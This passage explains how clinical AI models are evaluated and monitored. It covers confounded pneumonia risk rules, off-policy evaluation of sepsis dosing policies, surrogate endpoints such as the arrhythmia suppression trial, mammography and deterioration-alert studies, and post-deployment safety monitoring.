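The researchers knew how to remove the asthma rule from the neural networks, but they decided against using the networks on patients because they couldn't see what else the networks had learned. The networks might have learned a similar rule about pregnant women, for example. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had made the same mistake about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one number.

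Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on data from 14,199 pneumonia patients, and the asthma rule appeared again. The model also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, which they suspect has the same cause. It assigned a lower risk to patients who had not had a certain blood test, apparently because doctors skip that test when someone looks healthy. Like the neural networks and unlike the readable models, a large language model has no single number for asthma that a doctor could find and correct.

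### The AI Clinician

The pneumonia models only predicted who would die. In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, which recommended treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors treat the resulting fall in blood pressure with fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the balance between the two as still debated, so researchers had an open question to study using patient records.

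The system used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a rule for choosing actions, called a policy, that earns the highest total reward. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the developers trained it on 17,083 intensive care patients from MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston database that other researchers used to test DeepRare. They divided each stay into four-hour blocks and assigned each block to one of 750 patient states. For each state, the program estimated patients' chance of survival after each combination of fluid and vasopressor doses, and recommended the combination with the highest estimate. A follow-up a year later, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), presented the system as a demonstration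 that reinforcement learning could produce useful recommendations.

The 2018 study estimated that patients would do better under the AI's policy than under their doctors' decisions. It also found the lowest mortality among patients whose doctors had happened to give the doses the AI recommended. But doctors and the AI can easily agree on doses for patients who need little of either treatment, and those patients are likely to survive. Mortality could therefore be lowest where they agreed even if the AI's recommendations were no better than the doctors' own decisions.

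Critics have concentrated on how the developers evaluated the policy. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, counts the AI Clinician among three highly cited studies that did not check their results with fitted Q-evaluation, a method explained below. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, report another objection, from Jeter and colleagues, that the four-hour blocks can hide rapid changes in a patient's condition. If blood pressure collapses and a nurse raises the vasopressor dose ten minutes later, both events fall into the same block, and the program may be unable to determine which came first.

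### Judging a policy that no doctor followed

Off-policy evaluation estimates from old records how patients would have fared under a policy that their doctors did not follow. One way to do this is importance weighting, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to match the policy. If π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the policy gives treatment *a* to a patient in state *s*, and μ(*a*|*s*) is the probability that doctors gave it, then the weight of patient *i* is the product of these ratios over all the decisions in the patient's stay:

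*w*ᵢ = ∏ π(*a*|*s*) / μ(*a*|*s*)

With *G*ᵢ as the patient's outcome, the estimated value of the policy is

*V* = Σ *w*ᵢ*G*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

In the infection example, we can estimate the death rate under the policy "treat everyone". Doctors treated 80% of severe cases, so each treated severe patient gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. They treated 20% of mild cases, so each treated mild patient gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. Untreated patients get a weight of 0. The weighted deaths are 240 × 1.25 + 10 × 5 = 350, out of a total weight of 2,000, so the estimated death rate is 17.5%, the same as before.

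Uneven weights make the estimate less reliable. The effective sample size expresses the loss as the number of equally weighted patients who would carry about as much information:

ESS = (Σ *w*ᵢ)² / Σ *w*ᵢ²

The effective sample size here is 2,000² / 6,250 = 640, so the 1,000 treated patients count as 640. The loss is modest, but this example has only one decision. Three days in intensive care contain 18 four-hour blocks. If doctors chose the recommended doses half the time in each block, independently, only about 1 patient in 262,000 would have received the recommended doses throughout.

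With so few matching patients, a good result can be due to chance. In Sun and Tang's sepsis data, about 94% of patients survived. If one patient carries nearly all the weight, and that patient is no sicker than average, the estimated survival rate will be close to 100% about 94% of the time. When Sun and Tang compared many learned policies, estimated survival was close to 100% for those with the smallest effective sample sizes and fell as that size grew. A developer who picks the policy with the highest estimate will therefore tend to pick one supported by very little evidence.

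Shorter time blocks, which Jeter's criticism supports, make this worse because they add decisions. Effective sample sizes reached more than 350 with eight-hour blocks but only about 80 with one-hour blocks. Even so, Sun and Tang found that policies learned from one- or two-hour blocks performed best overall.

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the weights. It trains a model to predict how patients would fare under the policy, starting with the last decision of each stay, when the outcome is known. It then works backwards one decision at a time, using its predictions for later decisions. It uses all the records, including those of patients whose doctors departed from the policy. But if doctors almost never gave the recommended dose to patients in a certain state, the model has to extrapolate from other cases to predict what would have happened.

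Some researchers skip both methods and report the values that the learning program assigned to its chosen treatments. These values are usually too high, because the program chooses the treatment with the highest estimate, and the highest of several uncertain estimates is often an overestimate. In about 450 training runs on stroke records, Rhee found that these values were 5 to 131 times the results of fitted Q-evaluation.

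### A gain that disappeared in stroke records

Rhee's main experiment shows that fitted Q-evaluation can mislead too. It used 44,894 patients admitted to 20 South Korean hospitals after 2018 with a stroke caused by a blocked artery. The learned policy chose among six combinations of drugs that prevent clots, some with a cholesterol-lowering statin, early in the stay and again at discharge. The reward depended on the patient's disability three months later, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Importance weighting was useless because the effective sample size was only 0.21% of the actual sample size.

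Under fitted Q-evaluation, the policy appeared to do slightly better than the doctors. The apparent gain grew when Rhee added a penalty for patients who got worse within 72 hours. Rhee then trained a separate model to predict each patient's disability from 743 facts recorded before treatment, and subtracted the prediction from the actual result. The difference measured how much better or worse the patient had done than expected.

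| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month outcome | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| Three-month outcome and early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Three-month outcome, minus prediction | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Three-month outcome and early worsening, both minus prediction | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| One-year outcome (35,744 patients) | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
| One-year outcome, minus prediction | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

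The gain fell from +0.0101 to +0.0025, which is compatible with no gain. One point on the disability scale equals 0.167 in these units, so even the larger gain was only about 6% of a point. The *p*-values also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they come from 15 overlapping runs on the same patients.

Rhee calls the problem reward-embedded confounding, meaning that the reward mostly reflected how sick patients were when they arrived. In an exact calculation, subtracting the prediction would not change the comparison between the two policies, because a patient's expected outcome on arrival is the same whichever drug follows. The gain nearly vanished, which suggests that the evaluation had attributed differences between patients to the policy.

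The E-value, a common check for hidden confounding, had not detected this. It measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to account for a result. For the gain of +0.0101 it was 18.37, which would normally be very reassuring, although Rhee used an approximate conversion to calculate it. The E-value assesses confounding by factors missing from the records, but these patients' initial condition was recorded.

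Some of the fall in the three-month comparison could come from another difference between the two rewards. The original included an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery, and the version with the prediction subtracted had neither. The one-year comparison doesn't have this problem, because neither version of its final reward included the penalty or the bonus. In that comparison, the gain disappeared.

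The result also doesn't rule out using records to improve stroke care. Rhee estimates that subtracting the prediction may have removed up to 27% of a real effect, though the gain would still be only about 0.0045 after correcting for that. There was little left to improve because the hospitals already followed guidelines closely. More than 80% of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, received the recommended type of drug. Reinforcement learning also had almost no sequence to learn from, because 98.3% of the recorded facts were the same at both decisions.

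### A model that copied the withdrawal of care

Intensive care records include patients for whom doctors have stopped trying to prolong life. When a patient moves to comfort care, staff reduce the drugs that support blood pressure even as the blood tests get worse. Across studies of intensive care, doctors had withdrawn life-sustaining treatment from between 0% and 84% of the patients who died. The sepsis records have no label for when doctors withdrew treatment, so a program trained on them may learn to recommend less support for patients who are getting worse.

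Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, looked for this mistake in two models trained on MIMIC-III. The first, MedDT, imitated doctors' doses and took each patient's earlier doses as input. The second, HCT-RL, did not take earlier doses as input, and its training gave less weight to common dosing habits. Ren and Liao changed only the lactate level in real patients' data. Lactate is measured in the blood and rises when tissues lack oxygen, and guidelines call for more support as it rises.

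HCT-RL raised its doses steadily, by about 10% in all. MedDT's combined dose of fluids and vasopressors fell to about 15% below its starting point at moderate to high lactate, then partly recovered at the highest levels. On a newer set of records, MedDT gave less vasopressor for low blood pressure when the patient also had a racing heart and high lactate than when low blood pressure was the only problem.

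Yet MedDT scored better on the usual measures. Its doses were much closer to the doctors' doses, with an error of 0.0098 against 0.0742, and its fitted Q-evaluation score was slightly higher, at 65.29 against 63.43. A developer who relied on those scores would have chosen the model that gave less treatment to patients with higher lactate.

Comfort care is a plausible explanation, but Ren and Liao had to infer it because the records don't show which patients had moved to comfort care. Changing lactate while holding everything else constant may also produce combinations of values that no real patient could have. HCT-RL's training placed extra emphasis on active doses, which may have made it recommend treatment more often. And a model that adjusts doses in the direction the guideline recommends may still choose doses that don't help patients. Even so, the test takes little effort and needs no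 outcome data, so a hospital could run it on any dosing agent before use and reject one that fails.

Survival-based rewards can cause the opposite mistake. Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026), in *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?*, warn that every death counts as a failure in old sepsis data, which pushes models towards more aggressive treatment even for people who are dying. Komorowski also led the work on the AI Clinician. He and his co-authors want the data to record patients' wishes and whether recovery was still possible, which would help with both mistakes.

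### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

A model that doesn't recommend treatment can still affect it. If the model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw care. If the patient then dies, the prediction will appear correct in the records.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, illustrate this with a hypothetical cancer center. The center wants to spare some dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy, so it reserves the treatment for those whom a model expects to live longest. People with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook and lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the center is now withholding it from the patients whom it helps.

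Suppose half the patients have each type of tumour, and that when everyone received radiotherapy, 60% of the slow-growing group and 40% of the fast-growing group survived six months. Radiotherapy makes no difference to survival in the slow-growing group, but without it only 20% of the fast-growing group survive. Under the new policy, 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours therefore die within six months. Yet the model seems to improve. The chance that it ranks a survivor above a patient who died, counting ties as half, rises from 60% to 71%, because the survival gap between the two groups has widened.

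A careful hospital would notice that the model had predicted 40% survival and that only 20% survived. It would usually respond by updating the model with recent data. The updated model would then correctly predict 20%. But since nobody with a fast-growing tumour receives radiotherapy any more, the new records would contain no one whose survival could reveal the error.

If a model identifies patients at high risk of a heart attack and doctors treat them effectively, fewer of them have heart attacks and the model's predictions look less accurate. A hospital that monitors only accuracy might therefore switch off a helpful model and keep a harmful one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for the simple setting they study, that a model whose predicted rates match the actual rates both before and after its introduction cannot have changed any outcomes.

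Their results are mathematical and don't show how often this happens in hospitals. Komorowski and colleagues offer a more charitable reading of some apparent cases, in which clinicians correctly recognise that a patient is dying and withdrawing care changes little. Telling these cases from genuine ones requires comparison with similar patients whose care continued. A hospital that withdraws care from everyone with a given prediction will have no such patients.

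### The best case for learning from records

Researchers can avoid many of these errors by using trial emulation. They first write down the trial they would have liked to run, including who could enter, when treatment would start, what the alternatives would be and how long follow-up would last. They then apply those rules to the records.

A comparison can make a useless drug look effective if it starts counting deaths before treatment begins. Suppose a drug has no effect and doctors give it on the third day. Of 1,000 patients, 100 die in the first two days. Half of the remaining 900 receive the drug, and 10% of each half die later. In a simple comparison, 45 of 450 treated patients died (10%), as did 145 of 550 untreated patients (26%). The drug seems to cut the death rate by more than half because patients had to survive two days to receive it. An emulated trial would start counting on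 day three for everyone, and the difference would vanish.

In a well-known case, observational studies suggested that hormone therapy after menopause protected women against heart disease, but a large trial published in 2002 found no such protection from a common combination of hormones. When researchers later reanalysed one of the observational studies as an emulated trial, following women from the time they started treatment, much of the disagreement with the 2002 trial disappeared.

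Doubly robust estimation guards against a different mistake, a poor statistical model. It starts with a predicted outcome for every patient and then uses importance weights to correct the prediction errors. For a single decision, the estimate is the average over all patients of

predicted outcome under the policy + *w* × (actual outcome − predicted outcome under the treatment received)

The result is right on average if either the predictions or the weights are right. Suppose an analyst of the infection records wrongly predicts a 20% death rate for every treated patient. Among treated patients, 80 more severe cases and 30 fewer mild cases died than predicted. The correction is (1.25 × 80 − 5 × 30) / 2,000 = −0.025, which lowers the estimate from 20% to the correct 17.5%. But if nobody recorded severity, both the predictions and the weights are wrong, and the method fails.

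A natural experiment can work even in that case. Suppose ambulances take patients to one of two hospitals depending on their street, and one hospital gives the drug to 20 percentage points more of its patients than the other. If that hospital's death rate is 1.3 percentage points lower, the drug lowers the death rate by about 1.3 / 0.20 = 6.5 percentage points among patients whose treatment depended on which hospital they went to. The calculation doesn't use severity, because patients were sent to a hospital based on their street rather than their illness. It assumes that the hospitals are otherwise equally good.

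That assumption often fails. Rhee tried a natural experiment of this kind on the stroke records and found it uninformative because the factor that influenced treatment could also affect outcomes in other ways. Another design, which compares changes in outcomes between groups, failed because the groups' outcomes were already following different trends.

### Language models that recommend doses

Importance weighting and doubly robust estimation both require the probability that a policy would choose each treatment. An agent that writes its advice as free text doesn't provide these probabilities, so researchers can't easily evaluate it from records. To get them, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate doctors' choices among 25 combinations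 of fluid and vasopressor doses. They then read off the exact probability the model gave each combination.

For each decision, their system draws eight suggestions from the language model. A separate numerical model, trained on survival, then picks the suggestion it rates highest, favoring those on which its two estimates agree. If *F*(*a*) is the language model's total probability for all doses ranked no higher than *a*, and *F*⁻(*a*) the total for those ranked lower, the system chooses *a* with probability *F*(*a*)⁸ − *F*⁻(*a*)⁸. If the language model suggests the top-ranked dose only 20% of the time, the system chooses it 83% of the time (1 − 0.8⁸). Another language model then writes an explanation without access to the numerical model's ratings, so a doctor who reads it does not learn why the system chose that dose.

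On 500 patients from MIMIC-III, the system scored 0.214 higher than doctors by the doubly robust estimate (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300), where survival counts as +1 and death as −1, with a small discount for time. Ignoring the discount, that would mean about 11 fewer deaths per 100 patients in a group where only 15 per 100 died. Pei and colleagues do not interpret the difference as a change in mortality, and such a large benefit from adjusting two standard treatments is hard to believe.

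The effective sample size was 1.9 out of 500, and one patient accounted for two-thirds of the total weight. A version of the system without the preference for agreement had an estimated value of 1.022, above the maximum possible value of 1. Fitted Q-evaluation also favoured the system, but the doubly robust estimate uses the same predictions, so the two results aren't independent. At a hospital in Beijing, where the researchers kept the language model and retrained the numerical parts, the estimated gain was 0.058, with an interval that included zero (−0.043 to 0.172).

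The language model contributed little to the estimated gain. When Pei and colleagues replaced it with a simple numerical model of doctors' behaviour, the system did about as well. Qwen3-4B without this training did worse than doctors on both measures, and the larger Qwen3-14B was slightly behind them. These are small models, and the study did not test the strongest ones available in 2026. A stronger model may reproduce the sepsis guidelines more accurately, but it still could not determine how a patient would have fared on a dose they did not receive. It could help more by reading doctors' notes for signs of severity missing from the coded data, which Pei's system did not do.

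### From records to patients

Few learned policies seem to have been used to treat patients. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) lists earlier studies and marks six of them, on problems including sepsis and sedation, as "Retrospective evaluation only". A randomized trial would remove the main difficulty, because random assignment would balance severity between those who follow the policy and those who don't, whether or not anyone recorded it.

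A trial needs more patients to detect a smaller effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 24% to 17.5%, as in the infection example, researchers would need about 600 patients in each group. For a fall from 15% to 14%, they would need about 19,400. Measuring an early laboratory value instead of survival would make the trial smaller, but researchers could then approve a policy that improves that value without helping patients.

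This supports *outcome trials first* for common conditions such as sepsis, where a large trial is feasible and some gains found in records did not hold up. For small effects and rare diseases, records may be the only evidence available, and they can usually only suggest which policy to test.

Hospitals could also create better records by randomizing some treatment decisions. When doctors are evenly divided between two accepted treatments, as they sometimes are over fluids and vasopressors, a hospital could, with patients' consent, assign one at random. The hospital would then know the exact probability of each treatment, so importance weights for those decisions would no longer depend on guessing why a doctor chose one over the other.

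## Finding harm when outcomes arrive months later

Random assignment addresses confounding, but researchers still have to wait for the outcomes. Suppose a group of hospitals uses an AI tool on 500 patients a day, and the tool raises the share of patients who die within six months from 2.0% to 2.1%. By the time the first patients reach six months, the hospitals will have used the tool on about 90,000 people, and it will cause about 90 extra deaths among them.

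No doctor could pick out those 90 deaths, because about 1,800 of the 90,000 patients would have died anyway and the tool accounts for only one death in 21. Monthly totals are little more help. Among the 15,000 patients treated in a month, the tool raises the expected number of deaths from 300 to 315, but chance alone typically moves the total by about 17 in either direction.

A randomized trial can detect the difference if it is large enough. For death rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of patients needed in each group is about

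*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With death rates of 2.0% and 2.1%, each group needs about 315,000 patients. At 500 patients a day, enrolment would take nearly three and a half years, and the last outcomes would arrive six months later. The tool would cause 315 extra deaths if the trial ran to the end, compared with 630 if every patient received it over the same period.

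### When an early measurement can stand in for the outcome

Researchers can shorten the wait by using a surrogate outcome, which is an early measurement, such as a laboratory value, that takes the place of the outcome that matters to the patient. *Utilizing surrogate endpoints in clinical research* (2026) lists faster results and smaller trials among the advantages, but warns that surrogates may fail to capture harm.

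In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions for a valid surrogate, which *Informed decision‐making* gives in formal notation. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and a treatment that changes the surrogate must also change patients' average risk. The most demanding condition is that the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect. If *T* is the outcome, *S* the surrogate and *Z* the treatment, a simplified version is

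P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*)

This means that two patients with the same surrogate value have the same risk, whichever treatment they received.

Suppose 10% of patients with frequent extra heartbeats die within a year, compared with 5% of patients without them. A drug reduces the share of patients with frequent extra beats from 80% to 20%. If the drug affects survival only through those beats, one-year mortality falls from 9% to 6%. But if the drug also kills another 4% of patients in some other way, mortality rises to 10% while the surrogate improves just as much. The surrogate then fails Prentice's condition, because patients who take the drug die more often than untreated patients with the same number of extra beats.

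*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (2024) describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. One difficulty is that researchers need data on the real outcome to check the main condition, and they use surrogates to avoid waiting for that data.

*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (2025) describes a three-level scale for grading the evidence behind a surrogate endpoint. Agencies that decide whether a health system should pay for a treatment often use it. The weakest evidence is a plausible biological link between the surrogate and the outcome. A correlation between the two in individual patients is stronger. The strongest evidence comes from randomized trials showing that treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects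 on the outcome.

Even that evidence may not apply to an AI agent. Drug trials might show that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes, but an agent could reach the same blood pressure with doses that make frail patients faint and break a hip.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best-known failure of a surrogate involved extra heartbeats like those in the example. People who have them after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors expected drugs that suppress the beats to save lives. In the late 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this with encainide, flecainide and moricizine. It randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after confirming that a drug suppressed their extra beats, so treatment had already succeeded in every patient as measured by the surrogate.

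The researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide early because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch reports that after an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Heart rhythm disturbances, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 on placebo. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that the second phase, which tested moricizine, also ended early because cardiac deaths rose in the first two weeks of treatment and a long-term benefit looked unlikely.

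Nonfatal problems, including fainting and heart failure, were equally common in both groups. A doctor watching for side effects would therefore have had no warning before a patient died, and would probably have blamed the death on the patient's damaged heart.

The trial could detect the harm with only 1,498 patients because it was so large. For a difference of that size, the formula above gives a minimum of about 370 patients per group. An AI tool that makes many decisions slightly worse could cause more deaths in total and be far harder to detect.

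### A mammography trial that took almost five years

The largest outcome trial of clinical AI so far tested software for breast cancer screening in Sweden. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the software decided whether a mammogram needed one reader or two, and marked suspicious areas. The trial enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022. Its main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the count in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* in January 2026, almost five years after the first woman enrolled.

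There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 cancers against 93, with about 53,000 women in each group. The ratio of the rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher than without AI, and they narrowly did. The trial shows that the AI is unlikely to be much worse than a second reader, but it doesn't establish that AI prevents interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with an interval from 0.28 more to 0.70 fewer.

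Sensitivity was significantly higher in the AI group, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%. But sensitivity can rise without any fall in missed cancers. The published rates imply that screening found about 76 more cancers with AI (338 compared with 262), but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the other group (93), its sensitivity would still have been about 78%. Doctors might otherwise have found some of the extra cancers at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm.

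Interval cancers are themselves a surrogate for deaths from breast cancer, though a fairly good one. The AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48), which is encouraging, but researchers would have to follow the women for many more years to compare deaths.

### Alerts that summon a rapid response team

Deaths in hospital are quicker to count than harm that appears months later. Thomas Nahass and colleagues studied the Epic Deterioration Index, a score built into widely used hospital record software, at 11 RWJBarnabas Health hospitals in New Jersey. The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. When the score passes 60, the software alerts the phones of the hospital's rapid response team, which specialises in patients who are getting worse. It withholds the alert if the patient is already in intensive care or receiving comfort care, or has triggered a similar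 alert in the past six hours (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*).

Among 23,132 high-risk patients, the share who died in hospital fell from 23.1% before the alerts to 18.6% afterwards, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*. The share seen by rapid response teams rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

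Pennic calls this proof that the alerts reduced deaths, but a comparison of two periods can't separate the effect of the alerts from the effects of everything else that changed. AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%* (2024) reports that the same health system also introduced a sepsis alert and a new review of patient deaths. According to Becker's Hospital Review, its hospitals were still installing the record software, with completion due in October 2024.

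The mix of patients changed too. The crude odds of death fell by 24%, but by only 18% after the researchers adjusted for risk, so about a quarter of the fall reflects measured differences between patients. Unmeasured differences may remain. For example, if nurses began recording vital signs more often, more patients would briefly score above 60, including some who were not very sick, and the death rate among patients scoring above 60 would fall without anyone living longer. Nahass and colleagues credit staff training, greater awareness and alerts together, so another hospital that only switched on the alerts should not expect the same result.

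An earlier study of the same score, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), was better designed to isolate the effect of the alerts. It used regression discontinuity, which compares patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. A patient who scores 61 is much like one who scores 59, except that only the first triggers an alert. The findings apply only to patients near the threshold, and the study took place in four units of a single hospital.

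Randomization gives even better evidence. NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial of a different warning system, which used machine learning to analyse what nurses entered in patients' records. The researchers randomized 74 hospital units rather than individual patients, because a nurse who receives alerts about some patients may start to watch the others differently. Among about 60,000 admissions, 0.55% of patients in units with the system died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the other units, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.

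Patients in the same unit share staff and routines, which reduces the effective sample size. With an average of *m* patients per unit and a correlation of ρ between patients in a unit, the effective sample size is the number of patients divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With about 810 patients per unit and a correlation of only 0.001, the 60,000 admissions would be equivalent to roughly 33,000 independent admissions.

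In both this trial and the New Jersey study, software warned people who then decided what to do, so neither tested an agent. Both also counted deaths in hospital, which can fall if more dying patients go home or to a hospice.

### The case for measuring processes first

Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026), in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, argue against judging agents mainly by patients' outcomes. They propose that studies include measures of process among their main results and use outcomes as confirmation. One such measure is time to action, for example the hours between the first sign of kidney injury in a blood test and a visit from a kidney specialist. Another is how often, and in what circumstances, clinicians override the agent.

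They argue that outcomes such as hospital admissions and loss of kidney function take a long time to appear and depend on much besides the agent. If the process has improved, they say, researchers should not call the agent a failure just because a short study found no difference in outcomes.

They are right that such a study may prove little. If a trial of the tool in the opening example had 10,000 patients per group, its estimate of the difference in death rates would have a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points, four times the harm it was meant to detect. But a trial too small to show that an agent helps is usually also too small to rule out harm.

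A process measure is also a surrogate, so it needs the same evidence that improving it improves patient outcomes. The arrhythmia drugs would have passed a test based on suppressing extra beats. In the Kenyan trial described earlier, better documentation and treatment plans did not reduce treatment failure. Acting faster helps only if the action is right. An agent that quickly drafts an order for a blood thinner for a patient with a torn aorta would score well on time to action.

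It can even be unclear whether a rise in a measure is an improvement. The researchers in New Jersey presented more rapid response team visits as part of the success, while the regression discontinuity study counted calls to those teams among the escalations that earlier care should prevent.

Process measures are most convincing when trials have already shown that the measured step helps patients. If an agent's only effect is that more people receive a drug known to prevent kidney failure, repeating the drug trial would add little. Process measures are also good for identifying agents that don't work, because an alert can't help patients if nobody acts on it. When an agent changes which treatment a patient receives and no trial has compared the options, only patient outcomes can show whether the change was an improvement.

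### Monitoring before and during a rollout

A hospital can begin with silent running, in which the tool processes current patients' data but the clinicians treating them don't see its output. Staff can check whether it reads the right records, how often it would raise an alert and where it disagrees with clinicians, without exposing patients to its advice. The New Jersey hospitals checked how often their alerts fired and for which patients, and adjusted the alerts because they were too sensitive.

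Silent running can also provide a control group. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a 2024 study of 2,740 patients in four hospital units. The software created alerts for two groups of patients but sent staff the alerts for only one. Researchers can therefore compare the patients who triggered alerts in each group. The study was not randomized, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

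A hospital learns less from silent running when the agent takes several steps. If the agent would have ordered a different drug on Monday, the patient's laboratory results on Tuesday will still reflect the drug the doctor gave, and the agent will base its later recommendations on those results.

The next stage can be a staggered rollout, in which hospitals start using the tool at different times, ideally in random order. Hospitals still waiting serve as controls. Suppose the death rate at one hospital falls from 2.4% to 2.1% after it adopts a tool, while the rate at a hospital still waiting falls from 2.3% to 2.1% over the same months. A simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that the tool reduced the death rate by 0.3 percentage points. Subtracting the 0.2-point fall at the waiting hospital gives an estimated reduction of 0.1 points.

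RWJBarnabas tried its alerts at one hospital and then quickly extended them to the other ten. A slower rollout in random order would have had few drawbacks and shown much more about whether the alerts caused the fall in deaths. But even a staggered rollout can reach many hospitals before the first outcomes are known. If 11 hospitals start a month apart and the outcome takes six months to appear, outcomes for the first hospital's first month of patients won't be complete until the end of month seven, when seven hospitals are already using the tool.

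### Checking the results as they arrive

Hospitals can check the results as they arrive instead of waiting for a fixed number of patients, but repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If they run an ordinary test with a 5% false alarm rate at five evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. A sequential test sets stricter limits so that the overall rate stays at 5%.

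One version keeps a running score. In the opening example, each death within six months adds ln(0.021/0.020) = 0.0488 to the score, and each survivor subtracts about 0.00102. The hospitals stop using the tool if the score reaches ln(0.80/0.05) = 2.77, and conclude that it is not causing this much harm if the score falls to ln(0.20/0.95) = −1.56. These limits give about a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing the harm.

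If the tool raises the death rate to 2.1%, the test reaches a decision after an average of about 76,000 outcomes. The hospitals treat that many patients in five months, and the last of them need another six months of follow-up. When the decision comes, after about 11 months, the hospitals will have used the tool on some 166,000 patients and caused 166 extra deaths. Methods that count each death when it occurs can be faster if the harm appears early in the six months.

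Eleven months is well within the six years that made early release the better choice in the earlier example. But the test assumes the hospitals know the death rate without the tool is exactly 2.0%. A bad influenza season could raise that rate to 2.1% and set off the alarm, while a general improvement in care could hide harm from the tool. Comparing the tool with a control group treated at the same time avoids both problems, but requires roughly four times as many patients in total. The case for monitored release therefore depends on hospitals keeping some patients or sites without the tool, which many will be reluctant to do once they have bought it.

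Hospitals also need to decide in advance what they will do if a test raises an alarm. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a March paper from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy, recommends that hospitals define safety thresholds before a tool is used, name the people responsible for acting on them, and prepare a substitute way of working for when the tool is offline. Without that substitute, switching off a tool that staff rely on could itself cause harm.

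### Incident reports

Statistical tests are suited to common outcomes such as death. For rare injuries, hospitals rely on someone to notice and report them. Joyce and colleagues explain that this works poorly for AI because patients and their families, who are often the first to spot a mistake, usually don't know that the hospital used an AI tool. Clinicians may not know either, or may attribute the error to something else.

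The gap is widest for errors of omission. *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026) gives the example of software that detects 95% of lung nodules on chest X-rays. When it misses one, the radiologist may take the absence of a warning as reassurance and look less carefully. The hospital then records the missed nodule as the radiologist's oversight, without mentioning the software. The paper offers this as a hypothesis that nobody has yet tested directly, but it fits the study described earlier in which clinicians missed more diagnoses when an AI withheld its prediction.

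Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, has added an AI flag to its safety reports. When someone files a flagged report, a clinician and a monitor from the AI oversight team join the usual investigation. They also record near misses, which are errors that could have harmed a patient but didn't. Near misses are more common than injuries, and when an injury would take years to appear, they may be the only early evidence. But staff can flag only the errors they suspect AI contributed to.

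Underreporting matters most when cases are few. If staff report one injury in ten, and a tool injures three patients with a rare disease, the hospital has about a 27% chance of receiving even one report. Pooling reports from many hospitals improves the chance of spotting a pattern. The patient safety organisation ECRI opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*).

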